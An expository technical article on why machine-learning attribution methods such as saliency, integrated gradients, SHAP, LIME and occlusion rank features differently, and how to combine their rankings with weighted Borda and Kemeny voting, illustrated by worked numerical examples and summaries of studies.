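# Combining disagreeing attribution rankings by weighted vote: methods, conditions and shared bias

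## What attribution methods produce and why their rankings disagree

An attribution method scores how much each item contributes to a machine-learning model's output, or to a concept that the model represents. The items may be input features, such as a loan applicant's income or a word in a sentence, or components inside the model, such as neurons and the connections between them. Engineers use the scores to debug models and to explain their behaviour to others. They usually sort the items by score and read the top of the list. Dozens of methods exist, and they often rank the items differently for the same model and input.

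One response is to treat each method as a voter and merge the lists into one ranking, perhaps giving some methods more weight than others. Whether this helps depends on why the lists differ.

### The main families, on one small model

Take a model with four inputs,

$$f(x) = 24\,\min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + 7x_3 + 14x_4,$$

and the input $x = (1,\ 0.5,\ 2,\ 0.5)$, for which the output is 45. The first term has a cap: once $x_1 + x_2$ reaches 1, more of either changes nothing. Here the sum is 1.5, so the term sits above its cap. Many methods compare the input with a reference point, the baseline. The baseline here is all zeros, where the output is 0.

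Gradient methods use slopes. Saliency, or vanilla gradient, takes the slope of the output with respect to each input, which gives 0, 0, 7 and 14. Input × gradient multiplies each slope by the input's value (0, 0, 14, 7), and SmoothGrad averages the slope over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance each input has moved:

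$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ reaches its cap two thirds of the way along this line, so the average slope for each of these two inputs is 16, and the four scores are 16, 8, 14 and 7. They add up to 45, the whole difference between the output and the baseline output.

Propagation methods pass credit back from the output through the network, layer by layer. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the total credit constant from one layer to the next, while DeepLIFT distributes the difference between the output and the baseline output. Written as a network, the capped term is $24 - 24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where a ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The unit outputs zero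 at this input, so the basic LRP rule sends no credit through it to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The constant 24 absorbs the remainder, and the scores are 0, 0, 14 and 7. DeepLIFT uses the change in the unit's output, from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the input, and divides the credit for that change two to one. Its scores match those of integrated gradients here, but not in general.

Perturbation methods change the inputs and record how the output changes. Occlusion removes one input at a time. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 12, and setting $x_2$ to zero leaves it unchanged, because $x_1$ alone reaches the cap. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages how much each adds to the output. Input $x_1$ adds 24 if it comes before $x_2$ and 12 if it comes after, so its average is 18. The exact calculation is generally impractical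 beyond about twenty features, so a common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

LIME draws random variations of the input, gives nearby ones more weight, and fits a linear function to the model's outputs. The function's coefficients are the scores, and they depend on what counts as nearby. On this model, tiny variations reproduce the saliency scores, while equally weighted variations that switch whole inputs on and off reproduce the SHAP scores.

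The same applies to neurons if the four inputs are the activations of four neurons in a middle layer and $f$ is the rest of the network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers call input × gradient "attribution patching" when they apply it this way. Another kind of neuron ranking compares each neuron's activation on inputs that contain a concept, such as sentences in the past tense, with its activation on inputs that do not. Suppose the four neurons average 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 higher on past-tense sentences. Then $x_2$ ranks first, although setting it to zero does not change the output. Because the score does not use $f$, it measures where the network carries information about tense but not whether the output depends on that information.

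| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 0 | 7 | 14 | $x_4, x_3$, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ tied |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0 | 14 | 7 | $x_3, x_4$, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ tied |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 16 | 8 | 14 | 7 | $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ |
| Occlusion | 12 | 0 | 14 | 7 | $x_3, x_1, x_4, x_2$ |
| SHAP | 18 | 6 | 14 | 7 | $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ |
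| Concept difference (invented activations) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $x_2, x_4, x_3, x_1$ |

That makes six different rankings of four items, with no arithmetical error in any of them.

### From scores to rankings, and the distance between two rankings

The usual way to turn scores into a ranking is to sort by absolute value, so that a strong negative contribution counts as important. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of scores 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, where the second feature ranks first. Tied items share the average of the positions they would have filled. Sorting discards the signs and the gaps between scores. For example, integrated gradients puts $x_1$ only slightly ahead of $x_3$ (16 against 14), but the ranking doesn't show how small the difference is. Sorting does, however, make methods with different units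 comparable.

Three measures of agreement recur in this literature. The integrated-gradients ranking ($x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$) and the occlusion ranking ($x_3, x_1, x_4, x_2$) illustrate them.

Kendall distance counts the pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite order. Four items make six pairs. The rankings reverse two of these pairs, $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$, so the distance is 2. Kendall's $\tau$ rescales this count to run from 1 (same order) to −1 (exact reverse). Here, $\tau = 1 - 2 \cdot 2/6 \approx 0.33$.

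Spearman correlation works on positions. If $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two positions and $n$ the number of items, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Every item here moves by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$.

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of items that the two top-$k$ lists have in common, regardless of order. For this pair it is 0 at $k=1$, 1 at $k=2$ and 2/3 at $k=3$. The same two rankings can therefore appear to agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure and on $k$. This disagreement matters to a user who needs the single most important item, but not to one who needs a shortlist of two.

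### How large the disagreement is

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) introduced the term "disagreement problem". The study began with interviews of 25 data scientists at three US companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The data scientists used "conflict" to mean different top features, a different order among the top features, or opposite signs. Almost none counted different scores as a conflict, since 24 of the 25 thought scores from different methods were not comparable.

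The team then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, vanilla gradient, input × gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used two tables of personal data (COMPAS, with seven features of criminal defendants, and German Credit, with twenty features of loan applicants), a corpus of news texts and the ImageNet photographs. They measured agreement between methods in six ways. Four use the top-$k$ features: the share that two methods have in common, and the shares that also match in position, in sign, or in both. The other two are Spearman correlation and the fraction of feature pairs ranked in the same order.

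For a neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative Spearman correlation on several individual predictions. Agreement was worse on news text, where most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. LIME's average Spearman correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP correlated at 0.90 when both scored whole image segments, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, correlated at 0.001.

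Closely related methods also tended to agree. On the tabular data, vanilla gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and input × gradient with integrated gradients, but the two pairs did not agree with each other. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern for DistilBERT, a small language model, on five text datasets. Kendall $\tau$ was between 0.39 and 0.55 for integrated gradients and a version of SHAP built on it, and between 0.45 and 0.60 for DeepLIFT and its SHAP version. No other pair exceeded 0.29. Agreement between two methods may therefore come from a shared formula, in which case it is weak evidence that either is right.

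*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) ranks 17 features of a loan-default model by SHAP, averaged over 100 test applicants, and by LIME, averaged over 50. The top tens shared eight features, but the top threes shared only one, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. On the eight shared features, $\tau$ was 0.43, which is statistically indistinguishable from no relation with so few items. Some of the gap may come from the different samples. Still, as in the four-item example, the two lists contain mostly the same features in a different order.

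To study how people settle such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers, about half of them from the earlier interviews, pairs of clashing explanations from the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and input × gradient in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or the date of its paper, and another third concerned fit with intuition. In a further 23%, participants said in effect that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data. Of the 14 participants who reported such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to settle them, and two measured which explanation matched the model better. Fit with intuition is an especially poor guide for anyone who uses attribution to discover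 that a model relies on something it should not.

### Three causes of disagreement

Two methods can disagree and both be correct because they measure different quantities. Sarpong and Commey give a minimal example, the model $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients splits the credit equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, it gives all the credit to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ has changed. Methods can also differ in how they "remove" a feature. They can replace it with values drawn at random from the data, or with values that are plausible given the other features, and these agree only when the features are independent. In the six-way table above, occlusion, SHAP and integrated gradients use the same model, input and baseline. They differ only in how they treat $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which can partly substitute for the other.

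Methods that rely on random sampling give slightly different answers on every run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this variation. Patel trained a random forest to predict income from 12 features, then explained the same 120 people several times, changing only the random seed. The median Spearman correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP, with 1,500 sampled subsets, and 0.944 for LIME, with 5,000 variations, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Smaller samples would make the runs agree less. But these correlations are far higher than those between different methods on news text, and Krishna and colleagues had run their sampling methods either to convergence or with far more samples than earlier work recommends. Sampling noise can therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement they found. Saliency and integrated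 gradients involve no sampling, so they return the same ranking on every run.

A method can also have systematic error, meaning that it misses the quantity it estimates in the same direction every time. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this by training language models to classify random sequences of twenty tokens with random labels, so that no position carried any information. Over many sequences, the top-scoring token should then fall on every position about equally often. On a measure where 0 means no preference for any position, vanilla gradient scored 0.53 and integrated gradients 0.11 for one of the models on sequences of full stops and commas. Part of such a preference may come from the model, which can respond to position even after training on noise, but the model cannot explain the gap between two methods applied to it.

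Voting is suited to correcting only the disagreement that comes from noise. If several noisy rankings scatter around one target, and each independently puts a given pair of items in the right order 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time. Adding more such rankings increases that figure.

This does not happen when the methods measure different quantities, because their errors do not scatter around a common target. The merged ranking is then a compromise that may not match any of the quantities. Pratama and Tseng, whose own system averaged normalised SHAP and LIME scores, concluded that the result "is not the consensus of anything". Checking before the vote that the methods measure the same quantity avoids this problem.

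Systematic error is harder to correct by voting. A vote can correct a fault specific to one method, but only if the other methods rank the affected items correctly. Running the faulty method more times does not help, and if most of the methods share the fault, the combined ranking will have it too.

### Reliability needs a named intervention

The terms "right order" and "error" require a standard. A workable standard is the target ranking, which is the order the items would have under a stated intervention on the model if measurement were unlimited. An intervention specifies a change to the items, such as setting each to zero in turn, and the output to record. A method's reliability is how close its ranking is to the target ranking, measured for instance by Kendall distance.

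Suppose we set each input of the four-input model to zero, one at a time, and rank the inputs by how much the output falls. The target ranking is then $x_3, x_1, x_4, x_2$. Occlusion matches it exactly, SHAP is at distance 1 and integrated gradients is at distance 2. If we instead raise each input by 0.1, the output rises by 1.4 for $x_4$, by 0.7 for $x_3$, and not at all for $x_1$ or $x_2$. Saliency, which had looked like the outlier, matches this new target exactly.

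A majority vote of integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP on each pair of items gives the combined ranking $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$. Measured against the set-to-zero target, this ranking gets one pair wrong, which is better than integrated gradients and worse than occlusion. Measured against the raise-by-0.1 target, it gets three of the five untied pairs wrong, including two on which all three methods agreed. The votes are the same in both cases, so they can't show which target is relevant. The combined ranking is right or wrong only relative to a specified intervention. The choice of intervention also determines what counts as a systematic error, since a method that is biased as a measure of removal may be exact for small changes.

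The statement of the intervention has to specify what replaces the removed item. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a model that finds floods in radar images. They wanted to test faithfulness, which is how well relevance scores match the model's behaviour when someone removes the high-scoring regions. They first covered those regions with random noise, a standard choice, but the model then classified the covered regions as water regardless of what had been there, so the test measured the effect of the noise. They switched to replacing water pixels with the average background value and background pixels with the average water value, which is a different intervention and can have a different target ranking.

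Even a respected method may not closely match what it is meant to measure. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores with measured causal effects for a model's internal features. These features were extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a model's activations into more interpretable parts. Most of the associations between scores and effects were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

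## Preparing rankings so that they can be combined

A vote can correct noise but not differences in what the methods measure, so preparation starts by removing those differences. The next step is to choose how to handle signs, scales, ties and grouping. Each choice can change which item comes first, even if the methods and voting rule stay the same.

### Matching what the methods measure

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating a disagreement between two methods:

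1. Check that both methods explain the same scalar output and score items of the same granularity, such as pixels or whole image regions.
2. Compare their baselines and value functions. A value function gives the model's output when only some features are present, so it defines what "absent" means.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods pass all three checks and still differ.

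The same checks work before a vote. A mismatch at step 1 or 2 is a reason to recompute the scores.

Even a small difference in the output being explained can reorder items. A classifier usually computes a raw score, the logit, and converts it into a probability. Suppose the logit is 2, a probability of 0.88. Removing item A raises the logit to 3.2, and removing item B lowers it to 1. A has the larger effect on the logit (1.2 against 1), but B has the larger effect on the probability (0.15 against 0.08). For this reason, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* requires all methods applied to one model to explain the same output. The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with an average baseline disagreed on the sign of most features.

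Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) matched their methods in this way in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, which ranked the columns of relational databases by their influence on a neural network's predictions. Three of the four methods work by removing columns. One removes a single column at a time, and the other two estimate Shapley values. All three replaced a removed column with its average or, for categories, its most frequent value. To limit sampling error, the team ran one of the Shapley estimates until its hourly checkpoints stopped changing noticeably. The three methods ranked the columns similarly when the network predicted a number, but agreed markedly less when it predicted a class, so matched settings don't guarantee agreement. The fourth method, mask learning, looks for a small set of columns that together preserve the prediction.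 Its rankings often differed from the rest, probably because belonging to a sufficient set is not the same as making a large individual contribution.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) describes more exactly what can still differ. It covers methods that mask features, and compares only explanations of the same kind, such as two explanations of a single prediction. These can differ only in what replaces an absent feature (masking) and in how much of each interaction a feature gets credit for. A "pure" effect measures what changes when the feature is added to an input in which everything else is masked, so it ignores interactions. A "full" effect measures what changes when the feature is removed from the intact input, so it counts the feature's interactions entirely. The Shapley value lies in between. In the four-input model of the previous section, $x_1$ has a pure effect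 of 24, a full effect of 12 and a Shapley value of 18.

Their example is the model $f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$. $X_1$ is normally distributed around zero, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $X_4$ is normally distributed around the value of $X_3$. Take an input where all four features equal 1, and mask features with random draws from the data:

| Feature | Pure | Shapley | Full |
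|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_4$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$ moves them from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two such scores use the same masking, the gap between them for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve that feature, so the columns would be identical if there were no interactions.

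The choice of masking method can also change the order of the features. If the replacement values are instead plausible given the features that remain, $X_3$ and $X_4$ are each credited with the information they carry about the other. Their pure effects become 3 and 2.76, so $X_3$ moves above $X_4$.

GRANITE reduces both kinds of disagreement by splitting the data into regions where interactions or dependences are weak. In the example, $X_1$ has the same pure and full effect once $X_2$ is fixed at 1. On bike-rental data, splitting into two regions left 26–30% of the gap between full and pure effects on individual predictions, depending on the model, and splitting into up to eight regions left 3–4%. The method needs many regions when effects change smoothly, and it yields a separate ranking for each region. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which involve no masking.

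Even without the regions, separating masking effects from interaction effects helps match the methods in a vote to the target ranking. If the target comes from setting each item to zero in turn, it ranks items by their full effects with a zero baseline. A Shapley ranking can still approximate this target, but interactions will bias the approximation in a consistent direction.

### Signed or absolute scores

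Most methods give negative scores to items that lower the output. Suppose two methods score three items as follows.

| Item | Method 1 | Method 2 | Average score | Position by absolute value, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| C | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.15 | 3 |

The two methods give item A scores of opposite sign, which cancel when we average them. Both methods rank A first by absolute value, but by signed score one ranks it first and the other ranks it last.

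Whether to rank by signed scores or absolute values depends on the target ranking. If the intervention measures how far the output falls, the ranking should use signed scores, so that an item whose removal raises the output goes at the bottom. If it measures the size of the change in either direction, the ranking should use absolute values. In both cases, sign conflicts are worth checking before the vote because they may come from a baseline mismatch.

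Positive and negative scores from a single method can also cancel when an engineer averages them over many inputs. The full effect of $X_1$ in the GRANITE example is $3x_1x_2$, which averages to zero over the data although it is large for many individual inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* averages signed SHAP scores over 2,000 examples, but it also reports the share of examples with the majority sign. If that share is near one half, the average may hide large effects.

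A compromise is to rank by absolute value and penalise sign conflict. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, do this for DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP. For feature $j$, let $r_{lj}$ be its position in method $l$'s ranking by absolute value, and $n_j$ the number of methods that disagree on its sign. The ensemble orders features by

$$\frac{\sum_l w_{lj}\, r_{lj}}{\sum_l w_{lj}}\,(1 + 0.15\, n_j), \qquad w_{lj} = \frac{\sigma_l}{\sqrt{|\bar a_l|\,|a_{lj}|}},$$

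with the lowest value first. Here $a_{lj}$ is the score, and $\bar a_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of method $l$'s scores. A feature with scores $(v, v, -2v)$ averages to zero, but this formula keeps it in contention. Because the penalty multiplies the position, it has little effect near the top of the list. One dissenting method moves a feature from 1 to 1.15, or from 20 to 23.

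The weights $w_{lj}$ have a stronger effect. They grow as a score shrinks, so a method that scores a feature near zero can pull it down the list. Suppose three methods have the same mean and standard deviation and give a feature scores of 1, 1 and 0.01, which put it in positions 1, 1 and 10. The weights are then in the ratio 1:1:10, and the weighted position is 8.5, compared with a plain average of 4. A single low score can therefore nearly override the other methods' scores. The formula is also undefined when a score is exactly zero.

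Vascotto and colleagues compared the ensemble with a plain average of signed scores on eight tabular datasets. They measured robustness, meaning how little the ranking changes under small, realistic changes to the input, and checked whether robust inputs were also the ones on which three separately trained networks predicted the same class. The ensemble did better on four datasets and the plain average on three. The eighth was unusable for this test because the networks never disagreed. This is weak evidence for the ensemble, and it concerns stability rather than closeness to a target ranking.

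### Ranks or normalised scores

Averaging scores requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which item ranks first. Suppose one method gives A 0.4, B 0.1 and two other items 0.25 each, while a second gives B 0.75 and A 0.25. Both sets of scores sum to one, and B has the higher average (0.425 against 0.325). If we first divide each method's scores by its largest, A has the higher average (0.67 against 0.63). Scaling to a fixed sum gives more influence to a method that concentrates its credit on a few items.

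*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) combines attributions from repeated fits of a model and compares three such scalings with an average of ranks. The average of ranks is the same under all three scalings because none of them changes the order within a single fit.

Ranks have the opposite weakness, since they ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Here are two methods' scores for five items, with ranks in brackets.

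| Item | Method 1 | Method 2 | Average score | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (1) | 0.010 (5) | 0.305 | 3 |
| B | 0.30 (2) | 0.013 (2) | 0.157 | 2 |
| C | 0.05 (3) | 0.954 (1) | 0.502 | 2 |
| D | 0.03 (4) | 0.012 (3) | 0.021 | 3.5 |
| E | 0.02 (5) | 0.011 (4) | 0.016 | 4.5 |

Method 1 scores A 0.30 higher than B, which puts A one position ahead. Method 2 scores B only 0.003 higher than A, but this puts B three positions ahead because D and E fall between them. B therefore beats A on average position, even though Method 2 barely distinguishes the two. This problem grows with the number of items, since most neurons or pixels typically have scores near zero and their order is largely noise.

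Ranks are still the safer default when the methods' units have nothing in common, provided that something limits the influence of the tail. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, limit it by adding item and position weights to Kendall distance, so that swapping two irrelevant items adds less to the distance than swapping two important ones. A simpler remedy is to treat items with nearly equal scores as ties.

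### Ties and short lists

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues treat nearly equal scores as tied, using a threshold of 1% of the range of each method's scores. They go down the sorted list and start a new group of tied items whenever a score falls more than the threshold below the highest score in the current group.

In the five-item example, Method 2's threshold is about 0.009, so A, B, D and E are tied at position 3.5. Method 1's threshold is about 0.006, so its order doesn't change. The average positions become 2 for C, 2.25 for A and 2.75 for B, the same order as the average scores give. The 1% figure is arbitrary. For methods that involve sampling, the variation between repeated runs is a better guide to which gaps are real.

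Kendall distance also needs a rule for ties. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) uses a common one, in which a pair of items adds nothing to the distance if both rankings tie it and half a point if only one does. On the four-input model, saliency and occlusion reverse two pairs ($x_4$ with $x_3$ and $x_4$ with $x_1$), and only saliency ties $x_1$ with $x_2$, so the distance is 2.5. If one-sided ties added nothing, a method that gave every item the same score would be at distance zero from every ranking.

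Some methods return only their top $k$ items, so the remaining items must be given positions before the vote. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) treats any item in a list as ranked ahead of any item missing from it. If one list contains both items of a pair and the other contains neither, the second list gives no information about their order. A neutral penalty of one half for such a pair equals the average penalty over all possible ways to complete the lists.

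If a ranking lists only the top $k$ of $N$ items, a vote by position could place all the missing items just below the list ($k+1$), at the bottom ($N$), or at the average of the unfilled positions, $(N+k+1)/2$. With 20 items and a top five, these are positions 6, 20 and 13. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues use the average.

*The Borda class* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2021) compares the same three options for the Borda count, which gives $N-1$ points for first place, $N-2$ for second, and so on. The choice of option can decide the result. Suppose four methods rank three items. Two methods list only $a$, one ranks $b, c, a$, and one ranks $c, b, a$. Every pair of items is then tied. For example, two methods rank $a$ above $b$ and two rank $b$ above $a$.

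| Position of missing items | Points for $a$ | Points for $b$ | Points for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Just below the list | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that, among Borda-style rules for short lists, only the averaged version always produces a tie when every head-to-head comparison is tied.

All three options assume that a method omits an item because it ranks the item lower, but sometimes the method can't score the item at all. Gradient methods, for example, have no natural score for a category or a timestamp. In such cases the omission isn't evidence that the item is unimportant, and it makes more sense to average over the methods that did score it.

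### Pooling fine items into coarser ones

When one method scores pixels and another scores image regions, the pixel scores have to be pooled into regions before ranking, because summing rank positions, unlike summing scores, does not give a meaningful total.

Summing works for methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, since the pooled scores still have the same total. It does not work for occlusion. In the four-input model, the occlusion scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ sum to 12, but removing both lowers the output by 24. Occlusion therefore has to run again on the pooled items:

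| Method | $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, summed | 16 + 8 = 24 | 14 | 7 |
| SHAP, summed | 18 + 6 = 24 | 14 | 7 |
| Occlusion, run again | 24 | 14 | 7 |

Three methods that gave three different rankings now agree completely, since they differed only over $x_1$ and $x_2$. Herbinger and colleagues show more generally that when methods score whole groups, only interactions and dependences between groups can make them disagree. Pooling closely linked items can therefore remove a disagreement that a vote would only average, but the ranking then no longer distinguishes between the items in a group.

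Summing pixel scores favours large regions. A region of 100 pixels with scores of 0.01 outranks one of 10 pixels with scores of 0.05, even though the second's average is five times higher. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) tests a measure that corrects for size. It discards the lower half of the pixel scores and scores each region by the share of its pixels that remain. The study ranks the regions within each image before combining the ranks across images. Averaging the scores first would let a few images with unusually large scores dominate.

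Attribution scores for tabular data need pooling when a network represents a category by several yes/no inputs, one for each possible value. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP, as Vascotto and colleagues use them, give a score of zero to every input that is zero, so only the input for the observed value can have a nonzero score. Vascotto and colleagues assign that score to the original feature. Without this step, the zeros would fill the bottom of every ranking and make the methods look more alike than they are.

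## Combining rankings by Borda, Kemeny and other voting rules

Once the rankings are comparable, a voting rule merges them into one. Most of the literature concerns two rules. The Borda count, which dates from 1781, gives each item points for its position in each ranking. The Kemeny ranking, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, is the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the input rankings. The two rules can put different items first from the same rankings and weights.

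### Borda and Kemeny on the same five rankings

Let $r_l(i)$ be the position of item $i$ in method $l$'s ranking, with 1 at the top. Let $w_l$ be the method's weight and $n$ the number of items. Weighted Borda sorts the items, highest first, by

$$B(i) = \sum_l w_l\,\bigl(n - r_l(i)\bigr).$$

Weighted Kemeny chooses the ranking $\sigma$ with the lowest cost

$$C(\sigma) = \sum_l w_l\, K(\sigma, r_l),$$

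where $K$ is Kendall distance.

Suppose five methods, each with weight 1, rank three items. Three methods rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A. First place earns two points and second place one. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2 × 1 = 2, so the Borda order is B > A > C.

For Kemeny, we count the methods on each side of each pair. A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. The cost of a ranking is the number of methods it contradicts, added up over the pairs:

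| Ranking | Pair A, B | Pair A, C | Pair B, C | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B > A > C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B > C > A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A > C > B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C > A > B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| C > B > A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

A > B > C is the cheapest, so A leads.

The results differ because Borda counts the size of each gap in position, while Kemeny counts only its direction. Three methods put A one position above B, and two put B two positions above A. Borda therefore favours B, by 2 × 2 to 3 × 1, while Kemeny favours A, by three methods to two. The larger gap exists only because C sits between B and A in two of the rankings, so A wins under Borda too if we delete C.

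A is also the first choice of three methods out of five. *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) shows that Borda can fail to put such a majority favourite first, whatever points it gives to each position. The Kemeny ranking always puts it first.

There is a limit to how far Borda and Kemeny can diverge. *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) reports that each rule always ranks the other's winner above the other's last-placed item. One reason is that both rules use the same pairwise information. If $N(i,j)$ is the total weight of the methods that rank $i$ above $j$, then $B(i)$ is the sum of $N(i,j)$ over all other items $j$, and the Kemeny cost is the sum of $N(j,i)$ over all pairs in which $\sigma$ places $i$ above $j$. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (Romano, Coraggio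 and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole Kemeny procedure on a matrix of this kind. Once the matrix exists, the number of methods no longer affects the amount of computation the search needs.

### Borda as a mean, Kemeny as a median

Borda also minimises a distance. It returns the ranking with the smallest weighted sum of squared differences in position,

$$\sum_l w_l \sum_i \bigl(\sigma(i) - r_l(i)\bigr)^2 .$$

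To see why, let $\bar r(i)$ be the weighted mean position of item $i$ and $W$ the total weight. For each item, the weighted sum of squares equals $W(\sigma(i) - \bar r(i))^2$ plus a term that does not depend on $\sigma$. The best ranking therefore assigns the positions 1 to $n$ as close as possible to the mean positions. If an item with a better mean position were ranked below one with a worse mean position, swapping them would reduce the sum. So the best ranking sorts items by mean position, which is the Borda order because $B(i) = W(n - \bar r(i))$. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015) also notes that sorting by mean rank is equivalent to Borda.

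In the five-method example, the mean positions are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C. The sum of squared differences in position from the voters' rankings is 10 for B > A > C, 12 for A > B > C and 18 for B > C > A. Because Spearman correlation also depends on squared differences in position, Borda maximises the weighted average Spearman correlation with the voters. Kemeny does the same for Kendall's $\tau$.

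Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, place such rules in one family. They choose the combined explanation that minimises the sum of its distances to the individual explanations, each raised to a power $p$. With Kendall distance and $p = 1$, this is the Kemeny rule. Varying the distance and the power gives four rules:

| Distance based on | Power 1 | Power 2 |
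|---|---|---|
| Differences in position | Footrule ranking | Borda |
| Pairs in opposite order | Kemeny | Squared Kemeny |

The effect of the weights depends on the rule's power. The rules with power 1 behave like a median, which a majority can determine completely, while those with power 2 behave more like a mean, which moves when any input moves.

### When one method dictates the result

If one method has more than half of the total weight, Kemeny returns that method's ranking. The method is in the majority on every pair, so its ranking contradicts no majority, and any other ranking has more total weighted disagreement with the input rankings. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) illustrates this with a traveller who wants hotels sorted 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location. Kemeny returns the price ranking and ignores the other two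 criteria. Likewise, with weights of 0.6 for SHAP, 0.3 for LIME and 0.1 for occlusion, it returns the SHAP ranking unchanged.

A weighted Kemeny vote between two methods returns the ranking of the method with the larger weight, whether that weight is 0.51 or 0.99. If the weights are equal, their votes cancel out on every pair they order differently. Madarasi (2026) notes in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that every ranking that preserves the order of the pairs they agree on is then optimal. This includes both original rankings, so the vote cannot choose between them.

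When each of three methods has less than half the total weight, any two outweigh the third. Weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 therefore produce the same majority on every pair as equal weights do, as long as no method ties the pair. An engineer could put effort into estimating such weights and get the same combined ranking, because they make a difference only when the pairwise majorities conflict with one another.

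Methods with identical rankings also count as one method with their combined weight. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT rank the four inputs of the first section's model identically, so their shared ranking wins any equally weighted vote of three methods that includes both.

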